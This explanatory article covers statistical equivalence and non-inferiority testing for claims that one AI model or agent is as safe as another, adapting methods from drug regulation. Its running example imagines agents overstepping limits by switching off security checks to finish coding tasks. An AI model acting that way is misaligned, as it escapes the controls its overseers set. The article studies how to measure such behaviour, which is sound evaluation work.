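# Testing whether one AI model is as safe as another: equivalence and non-inferiority tests

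## Why "no significant difference" does not show equal safety

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests are statistical methods for showing that two things differ by less than some tolerable amount. Statisticians developed them mainly for drug regulation, where a manufacturer may have to show that a generic pill works like the branded one, or that a new medicine is not unacceptably worse than an old one. AI developers face a similar task when they replace a model with a newer version, or compress it to make it cheaper to run, and want to claim that the result is as safe as the original. Safety parity means that a candidate model is as safe as a reference model, within a stated margin.

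A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two models' scores on a safety benchmark does not show that the models are equally safe, although evaluators often conclude that it does.

### Two agents and a thousand tasks

Consider a fictional comparison of two agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Each runs inside a scaffold, the software that passes it tasks and carries out its actions. Agent A is the reference model and agent B is the candidate. An evaluator gives both the same 1,000 tasks, each of which offers a harmful shortcut, such as switching off a security check to finish a coding job faster. A takes the shortcut on 40 tasks and B on 46. A model's violation rate is the share of tasks on which it does the harmful thing, so a lower rate is safer. A's rate is 4.0% and B's is 4.6%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points (pp).

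These 1,000 tasks represent a far larger range of tasks that the agents might meet, and another 1,000 of the same kind would give somewhat different counts. The evaluator wants to compare the two agents' true rates, the rates they would show if testing continued forever.

Evaluators usually compare two models with a difference test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless there is strong enough evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true violation rate. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant, and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis.

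Suppose the evaluator treats the two sets of runs as independent samples. (They share their tasks, and a paired analysis can exploit that; it belongs with carrying out the test.) The standard error, roughly the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is then

√(0.040 × 0.960 / 1,000 + 0.046 × 0.954 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0091, or 0.91 pp.

The observed gap of 0.6 pp is about two thirds of a standard error. Two models with identical true rates would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p ≈ 0.51), so the difference is far from significant.

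A p-value of 0.51 means only that these data would be unsurprising if the rates were equal, and they would also be unsurprising under many unequal rates. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can occur either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. The p-value does not show which explanation is correct.

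A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of true differences that the data do not reject at a stated error rate. The 95% interval here is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.91, or −1.2 to +2.4 pp. At the lower end, B is slightly safer than A. At the upper end, if A's true rate is 4.0%, B's is 6.4%, so B takes the harmful shortcut 60% more often. An evaluator who reports "no difference" is reporting only zero and leaving out the other values in that range.

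### How a smaller evaluation helps the wrong side

A difference test can signal a difference where none exists (a type I error) or miss one that does exist (a type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits the chance of a type I error to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of a type II error, which depends on how large the true difference is and how much data the evaluator collects. A test's power is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion when the true difference has a stated size. If A's true misbehavior rate is 4% and B's is 6%, a difference test with 1,000 tasks per agent has a power of about 54%. It would therefore miss the difference about 46% of the time, even though B misbehaves 50% more often than A.

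Now make B clearly worse, with a true rate of 8% against A's 4%, and vary the size of the evaluation:

| Tasks per agent | Chance of "no significant difference" when B's true rate is double A's |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 300 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

A developer who wanted to report "no significant difference" about this agent would have a better chance of doing so by stopping at 100 tasks. The problem arises even when nobody cheats. Long agent tasks cost money and take time, so small evaluations are the natural choice, and they are also the most likely to find no significant difference. In the extreme case, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) puts it, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point about patients: removing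 participants from a trial makes an insignificant result much more likely, but it does not make the two groups any more alike.

Rare harms cause the same problem even in a fairly large evaluation. On 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark of harmful requests AdvBench, a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time will pass every prompt about 59% of the time. A model with half that rate will do so about 77% of the time, so a result with no failures barely distinguishes the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this as a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur still sees some value in such results, since for harms that occur on around 1% of prompts, passing all 520 is substantial evidence.

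*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives medicine's standard warning against treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. One of its examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although their own reported calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference they cared about existed, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting it. The chance of a significant result was also 5% if there was no difference, so the test could barely distinguish the two cases. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

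Another example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant effect, but the pooled results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, the non-significant results delayed recognition of the treatment for years.

Researchers still treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect, despite warnings against it. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten psychology journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding made this mistake. Their coding was strict, since it counted phrases such as "the groups were similar". But none of the 599 articles stated how small an effect would have to be to not matter, which they would need to do to defend "no effect"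 as shorthand for "too small to matter". Studies designed to show parity can also contain this mistake. Kummervold and colleagues found 16 telemedicine studies presented as non-inferiority studies, and seven of them had only tested for a difference, failed to find it, and claimed non-inferiority.

AI developers have not obviously done better. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The claims were mostly about general capability, so they are evidence about reporting habits rather than safety itself.

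### Reversing the burden of proof

The null hypothesis in a difference test is that the two models are equal, and anyone who claims otherwise must provide evidence. This is sensible when a developer claims an improvement, but not when the developer claims parity. A developer claiming parity wants the test not to reject the null hypothesis, and the easiest way to achieve that is to collect very little data.

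The remedy is to swap the hypotheses. The evaluator starts from the assumption that B is unacceptably worse than A, and the developer has to produce data that discredit it. "Unacceptably" needs a number, because no finite evaluation can show that two rates are exactly equal. That number is the margin, the largest difference in safety that the evaluator will tolerate, fixed before anyone sees the data. How to choose it is a question for later. Write *d* for the true difference, B's violation rate minus A's, and *M* for the margin:

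| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Difference test | *d* = 0 | The rates differ |
| Non-inferiority test | *d* ≥ *M* | B is not worse by the margin or more |
| Equivalence test | *d* ≤ −*M* or *d* ≥ *M* | The rates differ by less than the margin, in either direction |

The non-inferiority test is the natural choice for most safety claims, since few people would object to a candidate much safer than the reference. An equivalence test suits the stronger claim that two models are interchangeable on a given measure.

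Under either of these tests, an evaluation with too few tasks works against the person claiming parity. The confidence interval is wide, so the evaluator cannot reject the null hypothesis and has to report that the data do not show parity. This result does not show that B is dangerous. As Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass*, the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", not "inferior".

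Requiring enough power does not make the difference test a sound test of parity, because a more precise study can fail where a noisier one passes. Under this rule, "no significant difference" counts as evidence of parity only if the study would probably have caught a difference that mattered. The idea is reasonable, and it was long a standard method for comparing generic drugs with branded ones. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed the flaw. Suppose the margin is 20 units, and a noisy study observes a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6. The difference is not significant, and the estimated power to detect a difference of 20 is above the required 80%, so the rule declares the drugs equivalent. A more precise study observes the same difference with a standard error of only 2. The difference is now significant, so the rule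 does not declare the drugs equivalent, even though this study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

Schuirmann called this property illogical. He compared the approach with two one-sided tests (TOST), now the standard way to test for equivalence. With the sample size in his illustration, TOST reverses both verdicts, so the precise study shows equivalence and the noisy one does not.

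### Reading the verdict from the interval

Once the margin is in place, an evaluator can read the verdict from where the confidence interval lies. B is superior, meaning safer than A, if the whole interval lies below zero. B is non-inferior if the upper end lies below +*M*, wherever the lower end falls. The two models are equivalent if both ends lie between −*M* and +*M*. (Papers on drug trials often score outcomes so that higher is better, and then all the signs flip.)

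The table uses a margin of 2 percentage points, chosen only for illustration. All but two of its intervals are invented to show the possible cases.

| 95% interval for B minus A (pp) | Difference test | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 to −0.5 | B significantly safer | yes | no |
| −2.6 to +1.2 | not significant | yes | no |
| −1.3 to +1.5 | not significant | yes | yes |
| −1.2 to +2.4 (running example) | not significant | no | no |
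| +0.04 to +1.2 (same rates, 10,000 tasks) | B significantly worse | yes | yes |
| +0.9 to +3.1 | B significantly worse | no | no |

Three of the results are "not significant", but each has a different set of verdicts. The running example has the least informative set, because the evaluator cannot conclude either that B is worse than A or that B is within 2 pp of A. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower, but here it runs from −0.9 to +2.1 pp and still extends just past the 2 pp margin.

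The row for 10,000 tasks shows what happens if the evaluator runs ten times as many tasks and sees the same rates, with 400 violations for A and 460 for B. The p-value falls to about 0.04, so B is significantly worse than A, but it is also equivalent to A within 2 pp. Both results are correct because the data support a real difference that is smaller than the evaluator had agreed to tolerate. Schumi and Wittes describe the same situation in drug trials, where a single interval can show that a treatment is both "non-inferior" and "inferior". If this result seems alarming for a safety measure, the margin may be too wide.

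The difference test and the equivalence test address separate questions, so any combination of results is possible. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* lists the combinations: both tests may reject their null hypotheses, neither may, or only one may.

Two of these combinations have appeared in AI evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared how safe models appear under different scaffolds. For ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons) and equivalent to zero within ±2 percentage points. That margin represented the smallest difference that might plausibly change a deployment decision.

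*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) distinguishes two results that many papers would have reported as "no effect". It tested whether incidental features of a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to its user, were shifting the scores. For one small model on multiple-choice questions, the shift was −7.8 pp, and the data could not rule out a shift beyond ±15.2 pp. This established neither a difference nor equivalence, and the paper labels it "unresolved, not confirmed null". It reserves "confirmed null" for a free-form comparison with a shift of +0.7 pp, which passed an equivalence test at ±4.5 pp, a bound fixed beforehand.

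### Where the methods came from

Equivalence testing grew out of trouble with generic drugs. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* recounts that in 1967, some patients who had taken generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol had no trace of the active ingredient in their blood. The coating on some of the pills had kept the drug from dissolving. A few years later, there were reports of poisoning with the heart drug digoxin after a British manufacturer changed its process and unintentionally raised the amount that patients absorbed. Because two pills with the same dose of the same drug could act differently, regulators needed a way to establish that a given pair acted alike.

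*Bioequivalence* (Schall and Endrenyi, 2010) traces the debate over methods up to 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the guidance that settled the main rule. The manufacturer estimates the ratio of average absorption between the two products, and the 90% confidence interval for that ratio must fall entirely between 80% and 125%. The rule compares drug levels in the blood, so it relies on the assumption that products with similar blood levels will have similar effects on patients. Schall and Endrenyi report that this assumption has held up well, with essentially no published cases of an approved generic failing where the original worked, but there is no comparable record for a benchmark of harmful shortcuts.

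Non-inferiority testing comes from trials with an active control, in which the comparison group receives an existing treatment instead of a placebo. Withholding an effective treatment for a serious illness may be unethical, and a new drug that works no better may still be worth having because it has fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule. Researchers must then decide how much effectiveness they would give up for those advantages. FDA guidance on such trials covers only effectiveness and expressly makes no recommendations on using them to evaluate a drug's safety.

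## Stating the claim and choosing the reference model

The claim that agent B is as safe as agent A is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which tasks the agents face, what counts as harm, how many tries an attacker gets or how to count a run that crashes, and the verdict can change with any of these. Drug regulators had the same problem with claims about treatments, and they now expect the people planning a trial to write down its estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before collecting any data.

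### The parts of an estimand

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards, finished its framework for estimands in 2019. The US version is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). An estimand specifies the treatments, the patient population, the variable (the outcome for each patient) and a summary that turns individual outcomes into one comparison. The trial's planners must also decide how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as a patient stopping the drug halfway through.

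Many users count that decision as a fifth part of the estimand, although Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, doubt that the original guideline intended this. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies all five parts to AI agents. For the running example they might look like this:

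| Part | In a drug trial | For agents A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | New and existing drug, with doses | Exact model versions, scaffold, tools, step limit |
| Population | Adults with the disease | Coding tasks that offer a harmful shortcut |
| Variable | Heart attack within a year | Agent switches off a security check without permission |
| Summary | Difference in risk | B's violation rate minus A's, one attempt per task |
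| Intercurrent events | Patient stops taking the drug | Crashes, timeouts, refusals |

A model's name does not fully specify the treatment being tested. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and a change of scaffold alone can shift measured safety, as Gringras found in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. If A and B each run in the scaffold that their developer ships, the claim is about two products, which is legitimate but different from a claim about the models alone. Zhang similarly notes that comparing two configurations as deployed, with whatever extra computation each uses, answers a different question from comparing them under a common cap on computation.

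The choice of tasks can hide a difference. Suppose B's true violation rate is 6.5% and A's is 4% on tasks that all offer a shortcut. The gap of 2.5 pp exceeds the illustrative margin of 2 pp. If the evaluator adds an equal number of tasks with no shortcut, both rates halve and the gap shrinks to 1.25 pp, which is within the margin even though neither agent has changed.

Small changes in the definition of the outcome can matter just as much. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) describes two trials of the same antifungal drug, which succeeded in 49% of patients in the first trial and about 30% in the second. The trials defined persistent fever, one of the criteria for failure, differently. Results could differ by a similar amount if one evaluator counted both attempted and completed sabotage as violations and a later one counted only completed sabotage.

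The summary must be on the same scale as the margin, as the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) states explicitly. A rise from 4% to 6% is an absolute increase of 2 percentage points and a relative increase of 50%.

### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

The FDA document lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Each one changes the question that the comparison answers.

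| Strategy | What the evaluator counts | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The outcome, whether or not the event happened | Some of B's requests go to an older model when servers are busy, and those runs still count as B's |
| Composite | The event as part of the outcome | Crashing the test machine counts as a violation |
| While on treatment | The outcome up to the event | Violations before the time limit count |
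| Hypothetical | The outcome if the event had not happened | The evaluator estimates what the agent would have done with more time |
| Principal stratum | Only cases in which the event would not happen under either treatment | Only tasks that neither agent would refuse |

Some of these strategies tend to make two treatments look alike. If the older model that handles B's overflow is A, a treatment policy comparison partly compares A with itself. That may be the right estimand if users will get the same mixture, but it is a poor way to find out whether B is worse. The European Medicines Agency advises against the treatment policy strategy when patients switch to the other treatment in the trial. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

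With agents, evaluators are more often tempted to discard failed runs. Suppose A takes the harmful shortcut of switching off the security check on 40 of 1,000 tasks, and B does so on 80. In half of B's 80 cases, this also crashes the test machine, and the evaluator discards those 40 runs as technical failures. B's rate is now 40 out of 960, or 4.2%, against 4.0% for A. Discarding the runs has hidden that B took the shortcut twice as often. Rerunning the 40 tasks is not a safe fix either, because B gets another chance to behave well on tasks where it did harm.

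Failed runs are common enough to matter. In its analysis of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of trials as infrastructure errors. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents produced 768 scored runs, and another 341 ended in API failures, cancellations or infrastructure errors.

Benchmark designers disagree on how to handle timeouts and other interrupted runs. *EverydayBench* (2026) excludes any attempt interrupted by a timeout or execution failure and retries until one run finishes cleanly. *Accelerate Bench* counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures and replaces only runs that the infrastructure broke. *Benchmarks as Software* keeps runs that time out and grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass.

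The most useful rule for safety comes from *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure. It retries an attempt that fails before the agent starts work. After that, everything counts, including damage the agent does, so an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage stops the grading program from running, the attempt scores zero.

All of these benchmarks measure capability, so a score of zero counts against the agent. In a safety evaluation, an agent that crashes before doing anything has committed no violation, so recording the crash as a zero makes the agent look safer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) avoids this mistake by not counting unscored runs as refusals or successful restraint. Even random crashes shrink the measured gap between agents if the evaluator records them as safe. When 30% of both agents' runs crash early, true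 violation rates of 4% and 6.5% become 2.8% and 4.55%, and the gap falls from 2.5 to 1.75 percentage points.

Some runs will have no usable outcome whatever the rule. The FDA document separates such missing data from intercurrent events. An outage at the API provider seems to count as missing data, although Zhang lists infrastructure failures among the intercurrent events. The cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest violation rates the missing runs allow. If B has 46 known violations and 20 of its 1,000 runs are missing, its rate over all 1,000 is between 4.6% and 6.6%. That range is as wide as a 2 pp margin, even though only 2% of the runs are missing. Assuming that every missing run was a violation is often too pessimistic, but a developer who assumes something milder should have to explain why.

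Refusals are different, because refusing is something the agent does. Suppose B refuses 400 of the 1,000 tasks and takes the shortcut on 24 of the other 600. A refuses nothing and takes the shortcut 40 times, but only 10 of those cases fall among the 600 tasks that B attempted. The same data then support three conclusions:

| Comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Tasks that each agent attempted | 4.0% | 4.0% |
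| The 600 tasks that both attempted | 1.7% | 4.0% |

The middle row is a poor choice because it compares the agents on different tasks. Hernán and colleagues criticise a similar practice in medicine, analysing only the patients who kept to their treatment. The top row suits an operator who will send the agent every task and accept its refusals. The bottom row matters more if users are likely to reword a refused request until the agent accepts it. The developer should report B's 40% refusal rate alongside whichever row it chooses as the main claim.

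### One attempt or a hundred

A violation rate per attempt describes an attacker who tries once. Real attackers can often try again, and an agent that resists almost as well as another on a single attempt may do much worse over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For per-attempt rates of 1% and 2%:

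| Attempts | A (1% per attempt) | B (2% per attempt) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 pp |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 pp |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 pp |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 pp |

With a margin of 2 percentage points, B's true rate is within the margin for one attempt but far outside it for 100. By 1,000 attempts the two agents are equivalent again, because both are almost certain to fail at least once.

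Independence is a strong assumption because it requires each attempt to have the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. An agent might have a 1% violation rate because it always commits a violation on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. On a task picked at random, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1%, the same as for a single attempt, instead of the 63% it would be under independence. So two agents with the same single-attempt rate can be 62 pp apart after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could do better than 63%.

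One run per task cannot distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to repeat each task and include the number of attempts in the estimand. *InfraBench* gives each agent three attempts per task and reports both the average and the best result, to separate reliable success from occasional success. For a safety claim, the corresponding figure is the worst result. Rerunning failed tasks can also add attempts unintentionally. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure failures, because retrying an agent's own failures would turn every score into a best-of-several score.

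### Claims in one direction or two

Most safety parity claims should be one-sided, since it is not a problem if the candidate is safer than the reference. The European Medicines Agency's draft recognises "non-inferior safety" as an objective for drug trials, meaning that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

A two-sided claim makes sense when a change, such as compression, is supposed to leave the model's behaviour alone. Suppose the original takes the harmful shortcut on 4% of tasks and the compressed version takes it on 0.5%. The compressed version easily passes a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test would flag the difference. The compressed model may have become too weak to find the shortcut, or it may now refuse half its work. The developer did not intend this change and can no longer assume that other test results for the original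 carry over. The European Medicines Agency makes a related point about intercurrent events. If two treatments are supposed to be equivalent, a difference in how often patients stop taking them may be a sign that they are not. Similarly, if a compressed model times out twice as often as the original, the two may not be equivalent.

The developer has to choose which claim to test, such as superiority or non-inferiority, before seeing the results. The agency's draft describes sponsors who try to rescue a failed superiority trial by recasting it as a non-inferiority trial, which the agency rarely accepts. A lab that tried and failed to show that its new model was safer has the same problem if it then claims that the model is as safe as the reference model.

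### Which model to compare against

The usual reference is the candidate's predecessor. It is easy to obtain, it often runs in the same scaffold, and comparing the two tests whether the upgrade will make things worse for people who already use the product. The developer could instead choose the safest model available for the same job, much as the European Medicines Agency prefers the best available treatment as the reference for comparisons of risk. That model must be able to do the job, since a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero.

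A third option is a fixed anchor, one model that stays the reference for every later release. A fixed anchor can reveal a gradual decline that comparisons with the previous release miss. Suppose the first model has a violation rate of 4%, and each new release is 1 pp worse than the last but passes a non-inferiority test against its predecessor with a margin of 2 pp. After ten releases, the rate is 14%, even though each test result is correct because every release was within 2 pp of the one before.

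Medical statisticians call this drift biocreep. Fleming gives the example of a third-generation antifungal drug that succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second-generation drug. Advisers to the FDA judged the evidence inadequate. With a lenient margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, the drug could have passed and become the reference for a fourth generation. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about manufacturers testing new stents and heart valves only against the previous generation, which may be the closest parallel to model releases.

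### How much drift to expect

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. In each chain, an effective drug first beat a placebo, and ten new drugs were then tested in turn for non-inferiority to an already approved drug. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's estimated advantage over placebo. Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial (the constancy assumption). Even in the worst setting, only 6% of chains led to the approval of a drug that was nearly or completely useless.

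The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit shrank over time, with up to 16.3% of chains leading to approval of an ineffective drug. The figure reached 48% when the simulated researchers also ignored the uncertainty in their estimate of the reference drug's effect. The chains that led to such approvals had usually started with an overestimate of how well the first drug worked.

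In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the drugs already approved. One variation, which looks a lot like AI development, made each new drug likely to be slightly worse than the current standard. In one setting that used the correct statistical method, this raised the share of chains with an ineffective approval from zero to 23%. New models often build on their predecessors, so a small loss of safety in one release may well carry over into the next.

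The reassuring results also depend on a safeguard that a simple comparison with a predecessor lacks. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's rule carries the original placebo comparison through the whole chain, so the permitted loss shrinks as the drugs get weaker, whereas a margin of 2 pp against the latest model stays fixed. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is less reassuring. It considered settings such as pneumonia, where a drug can do harm by being meaningfully less effective than the best current one, and found that the risk of bio-creep may be great even if constancy holds. This study is the better guide for safety parity, because the concern there is a partial loss of safety rather than a complete absence of it.

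Whether drift happens in practice depends on how good the new candidates are. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) simulated which treatments would pass, using the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials. If 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed a typical trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. The 69% is an assumption, and there is evidence against it. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) found that new treatments did slightly better on average in 63 registered trials, and concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". AI releases may also get safer on average, but a developer can't show this just by reporting that each model passed against its predecessor, because a slow decline could produce the same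 results.

### Stopping the drift

The simplest remedy is to test every release against the same anchor. With an anchor at 4% and a margin of 2 pp, the release at 5% can pass. The next one, at 6%, is at the margin and should pass only by chance. A cumulative limit has the same effect. The developer fixes the total increase it will ever accept, and each release can use only the part that earlier releases have not used.

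Adding up the results of past comparisons is a poor way to enforce such a limit. In the example that drifts from 4% to 14%, suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 fresh tasks per model for each of the ten comparisons. The sum of the ten differences has a standard error of about 4.0 pp. Comparing the last model directly with the first, again with 1,000 tasks each, gives a standard error of about 1.3 pp.

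A direct comparison also avoids relying on old scores. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) examined 236 pooled analyses of placebo-controlled trials and found that drug effects were not constant over time, with the latest trial showing an effect about 12% smaller than the earlier trials had suggested. A model's measured violation rate can go out of date in the same way, as attackers find new methods or evaluators change the tasks. Drug researchers often have to use the old data anyway. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying margins partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. An AI developer that has kept the anchor's weights can instead run the anchor again alongside the candidate. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a medical version of this approach, which avoids biocreep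 by testing every length of a treatment in one trial instead of shortening it step by step.

An anchor can become too lenient if models improve. If a later release lowers the violation rate to 1%, an anchor at 4% would still allow the next release to rise to almost 6%. Testing against both the anchor and the best model so far prevents this but requires more runs.

Matching an unsafe reference doesn't show that a candidate is safe. A candidate that takes the harmful shortcut on 30.5% of tasks is well within 2 pp of a reference that does so on 30%, and a large enough evaluation would show parity. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin. In patients whose infections resist it, a new drug may match it only because neither works. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* therefore treats a well-established standard as a precondition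 for such trials, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI use the term "safe reference model". The developer needs separate evidence that A's violation rate is acceptable for the intended use, including at the number of attempts an attacker is likely to make.

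## Setting the margin

The running example uses a margin of 2 percentage points without justifying it. With a margin of 3 points, the same data would show that B is non-inferior to A, because the confidence interval for the difference ends at 2.4 points. The choice of margin can therefore determine the result, so a developer has to be able to defend it to someone who doubts the claim.

### How drug regulators derive a margin

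Drug regulators usually start from the established drug's effect. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines M1 as the entire effect of the established drug compared with a placebo, and M2 as the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so M1 has to be estimated from earlier trials.

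The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows the steps. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of the established drug, streptokinase, gave a pooled estimate of 2.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The FDA took the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1, as a cautious value for M1. It then judged that a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 percentage points. In the trial comparing reteplase directly with streptokinase, the confidence interval excluded a mortality increase of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

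This is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it typically uses two 95% intervals, one from the old trials to set M1 and one from the new trial to compare with the margin.

The European Medicines Agency gives a similar example in its draft guideline, on an outcome scale where higher is better. The established drug beats placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. If the margin is 4, a drug that passes is less than 4 points worse than the established one. It therefore still beats placebo by at least 10 − 4 = 6 points, which preserves at least 6/10, or 60%, of the effect.

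M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors think a larger difference would not matter. M1 is the established drug's whole effect, so ruling out only a loss greater than that would not show that the new drug did anything. The FDA is strict about M1 for the same reason. If the new trial's confidence interval extends beyond M1, the result is about as persuasive as a non-significant result against placebo. The FDA is more flexible about M2, and might accept a trial showing that the new drug preserves 48% of the effect when the target was 50%.

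### The synthesis method

The fixed-margin method uses the pessimistic ends of both the old and new intervals, so it allows for chance error in both at once. The synthesis method combines the old and new data into one estimate with one interval. It requires the new drug to preserve a certain fraction of the established drug's effect, without converting that fraction into a margin on the outcome scale.

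The two methods differ in how they combine the standard errors. In the European example, the standard error is 1.53 for the old trials and 3.06 for the new one. For the indirect comparison between the new drug and placebo, the combined standard errors are:

Fixed margin: 3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59

Synthesis: √(3.06² + 1.53²) ≈ 3.42

The fixed-margin figure is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is harder to pass. In the agency's example, the new drug scores 5 points better than the established one and passes under both methods. The methods would disagree if the new drug scored only 1.5 points better, with a 95% interval of −4.5 to +7.5. It would fail under the fixed-margin method because the interval extends below −4. To test for 60% preservation, the synthesis method adds the other 40% of the established drug's estimated effect to the new drug's result. This gives 1.5 + 0.4 × 13 = 6.7, with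 a standard error of about 3.12. The lower end of the 95% interval for this sum is 0.6, above zero, so the drug would pass.

The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2. EFSPI (2025), which represents statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to an earlier draft that stated the hypothesis in terms of M1. It called M1 "simply a nuisance parameter", meaning a quantity the analysis must account for but that is of no interest in itself. That objection is reasonable if the only question is whether a drug beats placebo, but a safety claim needs a limit that people can judge in terms of harm, and the synthesis method doesn't produce one.

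### The constancy assumption

Both methods rely on the constancy assumption that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Suppose its effect in the European example has shrunk from at least 10 points to 5. A new drug that is 4 points worse then preserves only 1 of those 5 points, or 20% of the effect. If the effect has shrunk to 3, the new drug could pass and still be worse than placebo. The new trial can't measure the change without a placebo group.

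The assumption can fail in many ways. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials run before some other heart drugs became standard. Nobody knows whether they add as much benefit for patients who also take the newer drugs.

Sometimes past trials don't support any margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. Five leaned in its favour, but in the largest, which was also among the most recent, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. The pooled confidence interval included the possibility of no effect, so the FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the reference drug in a non-inferiority trial of mortality. It also warned against excluding the largest trial just because its result differed from the others.

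### Safeguards as the established treatment

By analogy, M1 for an AI model could be the measured gain from its safeguards. Suppose agent A takes the harmful shortcut on 4% of 1,000 tasks, and the same model without its safety training and filters does so on 12%. The gain is 8 pp, with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 10.4 pp. The lower end gives an M1 of 5.6 pp, and a developer who wanted to preserve half the gain would set M2 at 2.8 pp. Agent B would pass, since the interval for its difference from agent A has an upper end of 2.4 pp.

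The analogy is most useful for finding margins that are too wide. If the safeguards reduced A's violation rate only from 5.5% to 4%, a margin of 2 percentage points would be larger than their 1.5-point effect. A candidate could then pass while being more dangerous than A would be without safeguards.

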